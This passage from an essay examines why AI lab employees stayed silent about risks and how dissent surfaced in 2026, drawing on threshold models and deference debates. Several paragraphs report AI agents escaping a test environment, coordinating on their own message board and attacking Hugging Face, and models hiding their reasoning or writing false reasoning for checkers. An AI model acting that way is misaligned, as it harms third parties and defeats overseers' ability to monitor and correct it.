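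Insiders can also be afraid to speak without good reason. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, but in hindsight often couldn't identify anything worth fearing. For a while, they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but were still scared of making someone angry enough to fire them. They advised looking for statements so reasonable that firing someone for them would clearly discredit the company.

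### Shares and a public listing

Money can discourage an employee from speaking even if no contract forbids it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was aiming in September 2026 to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing to list at more than $1 trillion.

Suppose an employee owns $20 million of shares in her company. If her public warning lowered the share price by 1%, she would lose $200,000. If the company could stop her from selling any of them, she might lose the use of the whole $20 million. OpenAI's old exit terms were therefore a much stronger reason for silence than share ownership alone.

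A stock market listing could make people quieter at first. American securities law limits how a company may promote its shares before a public sale, so lawyers commonly tell staff not to comment on the business. Although the limits are aimed at sales talk rather than warnings of catastrophe, an employee who isn't sure what she may say will probably say nothing, while her leaders can take legal advice and speak. Anthropic itself suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development days after filing confidentially for its listing, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

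A public listing may eventually free some people to speak. Once the shares trade on an exchange and any initial ban on selling has ended, former employees no longer need the company's permission to sell. Current employees will still have unvested shares to lose.

### A campaign inside Google DeepMind

Nanda's argument that influence inside a lab is worth protecting faced a hard test in early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Alexander Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, feared that this would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He tried to stop Google from agreeing and later published a long account of the attempt.

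Turner began by posting a message in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He noted their names and privately invited them to sign a petition, which gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two. The petition was addressed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had both signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped Dean would tell Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that he would leave if the company signed.

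Dean's one public step was to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon was punishing for refusing similar terms. But when Turner suggested over lunch that he lead a body to review military contracts, Dean didn't take up the idea. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff assess his 25-page proposal, but Turner never received their assessment. Other senior managers assured him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't sign. Turner resigned after Google signed a contract in April that allowed "any lawful government purpose" and, in his reading, put no binding limit on weapons or surveillance.

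Turner describes his private conversations only briefly and admits that readers can't check his account. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he would expect such a threat to have won at least some binding terms. This inference is weak, since Dean could have made the threat and failed. Outsiders can't tell colleagues who objected privately and lost from those who never objected.

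The campaign's clearest effect came from a public act. The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials became more wary of Google partly because its researchers had signed the brief. The internal messages, the petition and the proposal did not visibly change the contract. This counts against Nanda's view that quiet influence does more, but it is one case about weapons, and he was thinking mostly of efforts like persuading a lab to use safer training methods. Internal pressure does sometimes work at Google. Turner mentions that the company dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review.

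Turner said almost nothing in public about the deal while he fought it. He refused to speak to journalists even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from within and to treat people like Dean fairly. An outsider who counted resignations would also have missed most of the objectors. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reject classified AI contracts, but Turner knows of only one other person who left because of the deal.

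Some insiders fear that speaking out would hurt their team as well as themselves. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how companies such as Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic staff to build safeguards, lost interest, and reorganised the teams after some members spoke out.

But shares and lab press rules don't explain every case of silence Turner encountered. He also approached Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Russell told a conference that the safety association he helps to lead would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. Turner says the poll never took place and no statement appeared. He suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason.

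### How silence feeds on itself

Once enough people are quiet, their silence gives others a reason to be quiet too. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found the misunderstanding behind this among Princeton students in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). They asked 132 undergraduates to rate, from 1 to 11, how comfortable they felt with students' drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. The students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average, and the average student's at about 7. If they reported their own feelings honestly, they overestimated how comfortable other students were.

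The mistake is easy to make, because students see each other drinking at parties but rarely hear each other's misgivings. In a second study, Prentice and Miller found that students thought even their own friends were more comfortable with drinking than they were themselves. In a third, they questioned 50 students near the start of a term and again some weeks later. The men's own attitudes had moved towards what they wrongly believed was the norm, while the women's had not. Some of the gap between students' own comfort and the comfort they saw in others may have come from wanting to look responsible to a researcher, but that wouldn't easily explain the change in the men's attitudes.

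The change among the men matters most for AI labs. An employee who hides her doubts because she thinks her colleagues have none may eventually lose those doubts.

A fourth study was done at Princeton soon after the university banned beer kegs on campus. Students who thought their opinion of the ban differed from everyone else's were less willing to help protest it, even though the difference was largely imaginary.

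Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers want to slow down, and each would say so publicly if she thought at least 40 colleagues agreed. If each guesses that only 20 do, nobody speaks, and everyone takes the silence as a sign that the guess was right. This can happen without the lab threatening anyone. If a trustworthy poll then reported the true figure, all 60 would be willing to speak without having changed their minds about AI.

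The researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind thought fear of bad publicity spreads in much this way, with almost everyone watching what others treat as risky and very few acting on their own beliefs. Samuel Buteau, who co-wrote the post that Nanda and Soares were discussing, described a typical conversation with friends at labs. The friend says that colleagues would react badly to a call for an international agreement, and that speaking up might even get the friend fired. Buteau replies that the hostility may not be real, and that many colleagues might agree with the friend. Buteau hoped to persuade people to speak, which gave him a motive to believe this.

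Open argument inside a lab should correct much of this misunderstanding. Turner's colleagues could see more than 125 hearts under his message, and the people in Anthropic's group chat knew of each other's fears. Employees know much less about what people at rival companies privately think. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium wrote that they would probably quit if they believed large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, but they didn't believe it. They may be right. But if many people at the other labs are reasoning the same way, each is staying partly because the others are quiet.

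## What happened in 2026 when private doubts became public?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Within days, employees at three frontier labs were saying openly that AI might kill everyone or that their companies should slow down. Other people, including some of the labs' leaders, had spoken earlier in the year, although Coxon seemed to break a long silence. A serious accident in July had also given everyone a new reason to worry, so it is hard to tell how much of September's alarm was old doubt and how much was new.

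### From February to July

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, warning that the "world is in peril". He said its safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, and he listed bioterrorism among the dangers, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Two leading members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people, had left with similar complaints in 2024. Sharma's warning made the news, but it doesn't seem to have led his colleagues to speak out as Coxon's later did.

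In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had left their test environment and were talking to each other on a message board they had set up. Anthropic and Meta later reported similar cases, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). Nine people told reporters, in a story carried by The Irish Times, that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed the industry was building AI too fast.

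A petition for a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, titled *Pacing the Frontier*, also appeared in July. More than 1,100 lab employees had signed it by then, and the total later reached 1,386. They wrote that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Meta, like those at Anthropic, could therefore sign without contradicting everyone above them.

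### A resignation and its echoes

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site relaying The Wall Street Journal. He found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

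Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press, but that "I hear the same people express fear privately", as TheWrap reported. If so, some of the people junior staff look to for guidance were understating their fears in public. He named nobody and gave no number, so outsiders can't check how common this was.

Two senior colleagues had supported him by the next morning, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". Posting may have been less risky for them than it looked. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up that today's models pose little danger of this kind, and Anthropic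 pointed to that post when CNN asked for comment.

Inside Anthropic, the employee who wrote "It's what we've all been saying" added, "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and called this a good thing. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold their companies to their safety commitments.

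On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined them. Some leaders had raised concerns before Coxon did. Days before the resignation, Pachocki had warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them. Early in the year, Amodei had complained at Davos that AI was progressing too fast.

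### From staff organising to the stock market

By October some of the labs' best-known researchers were openly challenging company policy. Curi (2026) explains in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that they could take this risk because very few people have their skills and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

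It is unclear how much of this the staff achieved. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to public hostility towards AI. If regulation was coming anyway, a company had reason to support the version it disliked least. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. Curi presents the firings as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent has limits, but she doesn't report that the three had spoken out about safety. Whatever the reason, the news could have made nervous colleagues more cautious.

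Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested about four, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Coxon and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo joined the first of two rallies, where speakers wanted to stop AI systems from building their own successors. The arrests came at the second, where a group called Stop AI blocked the entrance, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. The insiders whom reporters identified had all left their companies, so the protest is weak evidence of what current staff think. David Krueger, an AI professor who spoke at the protest, doubted it would influence them much. He said some Anthropic workers had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", according to IBTimes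 UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

Five days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers said some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote out false reasoning to satisfy the people checking it. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

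Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared that their leaders would put profit first. She also described disagreements among insiders, some of whom thought researchers could find a way to control the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Some accounts of her article reduced it to a dispute between researchers and managers. The New Voice of Ukraine, for example, wrote that rank-and-file researchers and executives were split.

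On 28 November, Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Prominent people in AI safety outside the company had also turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety first.

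### How hidden dissent can surface all at once

Timur Kuran developed his theory of preference falsification partly to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, as in Iran in 1979 and Eastern Europe in 1989. He argues that people weigh the discomfort of hiding what they think against the risk of saying it. That risk falls as more people speak, because one critic is easier to punish than a thousand. A government can therefore seem secure even if most of its citizens want to be rid of it. A minor event may lead a few of them to speak, which makes it safer for others, and the government can lose its apparent support within weeks.

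Kuran also explained why such events look inevitable afterwards. Once the opposition has won, people who were content with the old government have a reason to say they always hated it. Historians who believe them all will overestimate how much hidden dissent there was.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the arithmetic of this kind of chain reaction in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before she will. Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The same arithmetic applies to researchers at a lab who are deciding whether to criticise it in public.

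1. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone.
2. One person has now spoken, which is enough for the researcher with threshold 1.
3. Two people have spoken, so the researcher with threshold 2 joins them, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number who speak falls from 100 to 1.

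The chain continues only if, at each point, more people are willing to speak than have already spoken. In the second lab, one person has spoken and only that person has a threshold of 1 or lower, so the chain stops.

An outsider would probably say the first lab was in revolt and the second had a lone crank, though the two labs are almost identical. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Thresholds also depend on more than opinions. A researcher who is terrified of AI might still wait for 90 colleagues if her visa depends on her job, while a mildly worried one with plenty of savings might go first.

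Real people are less rigid than this. They sometimes speak on impulse or lose their nerve. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. When people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time, practically every group reached full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took only about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

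These simulations make it less likely that a lab with thousands of staff would stay quiet for years only because it lacks one bold person. If many employees were willing to speak up once a few others had, somebody would probably have prompted them by accident. Long silence in a large lab suggests that most employees would speak up only after many others had, or that they don't have much to object to. However, the simulations assume that everyone can see how many others have spoken up, and that nobody loses a job for doing so too early.

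### Does the model fit?

The threshold model predicts differences like the one between February and September. Two people left Anthropic with grave warnings seven months apart, and only the second started a chain of public statements. Under the model, the quiet response to Sharma doesn't show that his colleagues were calm, because a few of them might have had slightly higher thresholds then. The content of the warnings may also have mattered. Coxon described what other people in the labs believed, which gave his colleagues something they could publicly confirm.

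People also appear to have been responding to each other. Hubinger and Marks were replying directly to Coxon. The Irish Times reported that Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, said people had long been scared of seeming too alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". His description matches what Kuran's theory predicts, but his campaigning gave him a strong reason to want people to speak out.

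The model fits badly in other ways. In Granovetter's first example everyone ends up speaking, but news reports from September name only a handful of current employees who spoke out, at companies that employ many thousands. Coxon also wasn't the first, since Leo Gao had already called the race to superintelligence really bad on a public forum and well over a thousand people had signed the July petition.

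The model treats speaking out as a single act, but lab employees could sign a petition alongside their chief executive, post that AI might kill everyone, accuse their own employer of recklessness, or resign. Each act would have its own set of thresholds. The mildest was the petition, which 1,386 people signed. Far fewer accused their employer by name while still working there, so most of those who privately thought their employer reckless may have stayed silent about it.

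Several people can also speak publicly in the same week without influencing each other, because they are responding to the same events. Many researchers had read about the same attack on Hugging Face and seen the same jump in what models could do. Some of them would probably have spoken that autumn even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

### Old doubts or changed minds?

If the doubts were old, there should be evidence of them from before the summer, such as messages, drafts or remarks to friends. People who spoke in September should mostly have repeated what they already thought, without needing a new reason. If the summer's events changed people's minds instead, what they said in private should have changed too, and they should mention particular incidents or test results. Those who saw the evidence first should also have become worried first.

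The messages in Anthropic's group chat are the best evidence that the doubts existed before they became public. An employee could exaggerate to a journalist, but "what we've all been saying" was addressed to colleagues who would know if it wasn't true. The word "all" may not be literal, and the reports don't give the date when such talk began. The remark would fit worries that began in July as well as it would fit worries that began in 2024. Hubinger backed Coxon by the next morning, which also suggests earlier doubts, because he had probably already settled on his estimate of the risk.

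Coxon himself fits both readings. He called his decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "kind of snapped", and said that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made him more worried. His choice of employer is better evidence of his earlier views than his memory is, because he made it before any of this happened. He moved to Anthropic in the spring for its safety reputation, so he presumably thought then that a lab could be a responsible place to work, but by September he no longer did.

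The attack could also have led people to speak without making them any more afraid. In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that warning shots like this one had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a slower pace, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. An engineer who had feared AI for years might have kept quiet because she thought nothing could stop the race. If the attack persuaded her that an agreement was possible, she had a new reason to speak.

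The closest thing to a record of private views over time comes from journalists. VandeHei and Allen had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months before September, and wrote that these people had sounded "increasingly spooked". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that in June the commentator Andrew Curran noticed attitudes shifting among lab staff he knew, which he attributed to more persistent models and the capabilities that appeared in internal tests. Roy Bahat, an investor, said that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were now "sounding terrified". All three accounts suggest that people changed their minds, and Curran's date would put the change before the Hugging Face attack. But people may have become franker with reporters and friends without becoming more afraid.

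At least some of the doubts that Mills reported in November must have been new, not hidden for years, because her sources were worried about particular unreleased models that hadn't existed years earlier. They also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

The two readings seem to fit different beliefs. The belief that AI could kill everyone was old and not really hidden, since Altman had warned in 2023 that AI could do the world grievous harm. The belief that the labs should slow down now, or stop training new models, seems to have spread during the summer and autumn as people saw what the models did. The doubt most likely to be both old and hidden is that one's own company is not acting responsibly. Employees risk the most by expressing that doubt, so it is the hardest for outsiders to measure.

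### A few dozen voices

Most reports of what staff privately think rely on small numbers of people.

| Report | People behind it |
|---|---|
| The Irish Times, September | A dozen employees across several companies. Nine described the July meetings, and six described appeals to executives for a pause. |
| VandeHei and Allen, September | Dozens of people over several months, and three who posted under their own names |
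| Mills, November | More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates |
| Nolan, November | Three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company |

Even if everyone who spoke to Mills had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about 0.5% of its staff. She also reported on OpenAI, and some of her sources were outside both companies. Mills, VandeHei and Allen all write for Axios, so their two articles may share some sources. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to seek out a journalist. Two dozen unnamed sources can show that a dispute exists and what it is about, but not which side has more support.

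Details also change as one outlet repeats another. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Scripps News reported his figure as under 10%, and The New Voice of Ukraine said only that it was above zero. An insider's own words, when available, are a better source for what they believe than news reports.

The petition covers far more people than the interviews, and its signatories are not anonymous. But neither source can show how many employees secretly thought their own company was reckless, because the petition's request was so mild and there were only a few dozen interviews.

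### Earlier silence and later agreement

Some lab staff, including people at Anthropic, stayed quiet in early 2026 though they were not content, so their silence could mislead outsiders. Some of them may have been senior, if Coxon was right about what they told him in private. This is direct evidence that staff deferred in public, which outsiders had mostly had to guess at until then.

The earlier calm was not necessarily all pretence. Some employees may have been sincerely optimistic until June or July and then changed their minds for good reasons. Others may have been optimistic throughout and still be optimistic, but coverage of a rebellion could easily miss them. If Krueger is right about Anthropic's workers, many still trust the company, which is the private deference Buck Shlegeris complained about in 2025.

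The new consensus needs the same scrutiny as the old one. After 12 September, an Anthropic employee who called for a slowdown was taking the same position as her chief executive, Dario Amodei. She might have believed it for years, or the Hugging Face attack might have convinced her. She might also have adopted it because Amodei had, in which case she would have adopted the opposite view if he had argued for it.

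## Does the safety community outside the labs have the same fault?

People outside the labs also defer to others, often to lab staff. Members of the AI safety community have argued openly about this deference for years and have described several plausible ways it could mislead them. But they have measured almost none of these effects, so nobody can yet say whether outsiders reason better than lab staff.

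### How lab views reach outsiders

Some people outside the labs assume that lab staff have already thought of their concerns. When someone posted *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suspected that people at Anthropic were already considering these issues and doubted that the post was needed. Another commenter thought many newcomers to AI safety like Anthropic by default because of its association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The first commenter may have been right about Anthropic, but if everyone with the same worry reasons this way, nobody will tell a lab about a problem it has overlooked.

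Outsiders who lack access to the newest models can also doubt the value of their own work. David Krueger, the professor who spoke at the protest outside Anthropic, told Transformer that research can feel less relevant to people who do it without those models. But some lab employees reported having little more access than academics do, so an outsider who assumes that every employee has seen decisive evidence will give some of them too much credit.

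People also move between the labs and the organisations around them. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. When Joe Carlsmith left the same funder to help design Claude's character, he showed his farewell post, *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but readers can't tell whether showing it to them first made him more cautious. The founder and several researchers of METR, which tests the labs' models, came from frontier labs. Their experience probably helps them ask better questions, but they may also have brought some of the labs' assumptions.

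Many of these people are friends. Dario Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, while Amodei and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier lab. People believe a friend's private reassurance more easily than a press release, and nobody else can check what the friend told them.

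Lab staff also fund outside organisations. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that effective altruism made AI safety a priority, which drew its members into AI companies, where some became rich and began donating to effective altruist organisations. The Anthropic employee who said his shares barely affected him explained that colleagues with far more shares will donate to much the same causes. He would therefore have a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned nothing. The director of a charity that expects a third of its income from Anthropic's staff also has a reason to hope the company does well, even if the director has never worked there and no donor ever asks for a favour.

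Career advice may have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, has recommended that engineers join Anthropic, and some forum members have long objected to this. A student who spends two years preparing for a lab job will learn what the lab considers important before meeting anyone who works there. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that much of effective altruism's work on AI risk seems to function as a "talent pipeline for Anthropic".

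### Does half the talent work at one company?

In a 2026 argument on LessWrong, one participant claimed that more than half of the AI safety people in effective altruism, weighted by talent, work at Anthropic. When asked for the basis, the participant said they had made spreadsheets over the years and checked the figure with other people, and that their best guess was about 55%. Listing each organisation's staff gave a higher figure, which the participant thought was an overcount. Another participant doubted the claim, especially if it included people in non-technical jobs.

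The weights could decide the answer. Suppose 400 people in the movement work on AI safety and 160 of them, or 40%, are at Anthropic. If the person counting thinks each of those 160 is worth two people elsewhere, Anthropic's share rises to 57%.

The two participants also disagreed about what the overlap would mean. The first argued that employment is about the strongest common form of deference, so a movement with so many members at one company would defer to it a great deal. The sceptic replied that people in the Bay Area often have close social ties but very different opinions, and thought Anthropic's leaders disagreed with most effective altruists who work on AI safety.

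Bensinger had started the argument by attributing a shared outlook to Amodei and a group of "Open-Phil-ish people". He accused them of refusing to speculate about dangers that aren't yet visible, assuming that governments can't coordinate, and playing down their fears to protect their influence. The blogger Scott Alexander defended them by citing their public statements. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50% and said that if everyone agreed with him, the world would probably pause AI development. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

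Buck Shlegeris thought both men were confused about who believes what. In his view, Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, while the people who worked on that risk at Open Philanthropy in 2022 generally put it higher and had been studying it in detail for years. (This is consistent with Amodei's 25% figure, since AI could go badly in other ways.) Shlegeris had never felt pressure from the Open Philanthropy group to play down his concerns. If he is right, that supports the sceptic, because years of friendship and shared work didn't make the two groups agree.

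Bensinger apologised for seeming to criticise everyone at the funder and accepted that many of its staff hold reasonable views. But he maintained that uninformed people wouldn't learn how dangerous the situation is from Anthropic's average public statement, weighted by how visible the company makes it. Alexander's quotations don't refute this, because Amodei gave the 25% figure when asked for it in an on-stage interview. Nobody in the exchange had systematically counted the company's statements, though, so Bensinger's claim is still an impression.

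Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, was more pessimistic. He had come to think that reasonable beliefs were more common than he had supposed among people just below the leaders of these organisations, but that this made surprisingly little difference to what became a priority. If so, a community could have many independent thinkers and still act on the opinions of a few.

### The argument over deference in effective altruism

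In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) wrote that he often met people who had been deeply involved in effective altruism for years but still deferred to others on major questions, such as which cause to work on. He used two invented donors to show when this is a mistake. John has read one book about effective altruism, doesn't plan to go much further, and gives to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Sally has worked in the movement for years and knows of promising projects that most people have missed. She spends dozens of hours investigating a couple of them, then gives her money to professional grantmakers because she assumes they know better. Savoie thought John had chosen well but Sally had wasted her knowledge. If most people behave like Sally, the movement relies on very few people to notice what it is missing.

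Savoie's evidence was his own conversations. In the first reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, asked what Savoie was comparing the movement with. Kokotajlo thought effective altruists might defer no more than law students or other groups he had known, but were much more likely to admit it, whereas other people would say "I think X" without explaining why. A community that admits its deference could therefore look worse than one that hides it. A commenter called Judith answered that the movement still defers a lot by the standards it claims to follow. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had found this particularly frustrating on subjects he knew well, such as when advanced AI will arrive.

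Another commenter thought it suspicious that so many effective altruists were longtermists, who give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future. Moral philosophy has few settled answers, so people who think for themselves should end up with a wide range of views. This is a reasonable point, but the same pattern could appear if longtermists are more likely to join the movement.

Stefan Schubert argued that effective altruists defer too little. He thought people generally give their own beliefs far too much weight and should give other people's equal weight. When someone asked for examples, he said he couldn't demonstrate any, because whether a person should have deferred depends on who was right. Savoie replied with two projects that he considered extremely valuable and that experienced people had advised against: Charity Entrepreneurship, which he helped found, and FTX, a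 cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes. FTX collapsed five months later, and a jury went on to convict its founder of fraud. The advice against FTX now looks excellent, so that example supports Schubert more than Savoie.

A commenter called Emrik used arithmetic to show what is wrong with giving everyone's estimate equal weight. Suppose two people start with odds of 1 to 6 that a claim is true, which is a probability of about 14%. The first sees evidence that raises her odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The second sees completely different evidence that raises his to 1 to 2, or 33%. If they give each other's estimates equal weight, they will settle near 50%. But his evidence tripled his odds, so she should triple hers, to 6 to 1, or 86%. Although he is less confident than she is, learning his estimate should make her more confident. This works only if their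 evidence is different. If he had seen only part of what she saw, she should stay at 67%.

Emrik also thought that how much people should defer depends on their role. Someone who allocates money should use everyone's opinions. A forecaster whom others rely on should mostly report an independent impression, and a researcher looking for new ideas should avoid thinking like everyone else. Emrik considered the movement surprisingly healthy, because junior people defer to senior ones while senior people try to stand out, so opinions rarely get passed back to the people they came from. This would be much less reassuring if the senior people all trusted the same lab.

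In a 2022 forum essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguished two kinds of deferring. An employee can accept her boss's view because he probably knows better, or she can go along with it without being convinced because somebody has to decide. He worried that people confuse the two and come to believe what they had only agreed to act on. He thought effective altruists make this worse by hesitating to ask for obedience. An organisation that won't tell its staff to follow a plan they doubt may instead put social pressure on them to believe in it. He supported his argument with everyday examples, not data. Michael Plant, another forum member, found the essay "chilling" at a time when the movement had a lot of new money and seemed to be promoting one set of priorities. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was trying to prevent pressure to believe what leaders believe.

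In *Dangers of deference*, written the same year, TsviBT argued that a borrowed opinion comes without the detailed content that led to it, so the person who holds it can't act on it effectively or update it correctly. For example, someone who has borrowed the belief that AGI will arrive by 2035 won't know whether a shortage of chips should change the date. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, TsviBT added that people who want to keep a borrowed belief are tempted to pretend they worked it out themselves, because a norm of debate requires anyone who can't defend a claim to give it up.

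TsviBT mentored many newcomers to AI risk and watched them ask established experts at workshops what was important and what to work on. TsviBT tried to explain that the field had no settled methods and that the newcomers were adopting a consensus, but never managed to convey why this mattered. This is one mentor's experience, but it comes from several training programmes and concerns people who are still forming their views.

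### Six forecasts from two forecasters

Suppose six people read the same two forecasters on when AI will be able to do most office work. Ruth predicts 2036 and Omar predicts 2044, and all six pick a date near the middle. When a funder asks them for the date, four say 2040, one says 2039 and one says 2041. She wrongly concludes that the question is nearly settled.

Suppose Ruth's and Omar's errors are independent, each with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of eight years. Their average has a standard deviation of 8/√2, or about 5.7 years, so the funder should be about 95% confident that the true date lies between 2029 and 2051. If she mistakes the six people for independent forecasters, each as accurate as that average, she will divide 5.7 by √6 and get 2.3 years. Her range will shrink to roughly 2035 to 2045. She will put the chance of such AI before 2033 at about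 one in 800 instead of about one in nine, and she may refuse to fund any preparation for it.

The six people could also appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose Omar finds a mistake and moves his date to 2034, which lowers the midpoint to 2035. If only three of the six hear about this, the funder will hear 2035 from them and 2040 from the other three, and may think there are two schools of thought. Cotton-Barratt noted this kind of delay, in which people go on repeating a view after its source has changed it.

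Each of the six people decided that Ruth and Omar were worth following, so their answers still give her evidence about whom to trust, but not six new estimates of the date.

Ruth and Omar may not be independent either. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He based this partly on METR's graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Anyone else who relies on that graph will share any errors in it. If Ruth and Omar both relied on it, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5 as a result, their two forecasts would be worth only about 1.3 independent ones. Because Alexander says what he based his dates on, his readers can at least notice the overlap.

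People who give the same date may mean different events. When the philosopher Toby Ord quotes forecasts in *Broad Timelines*, he says which definition each forecaster is using. He quotes Amodei, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a month later said "possibly". Someone who heard only the first remark would have kept repeating a more confident forecast than Amodei's own.

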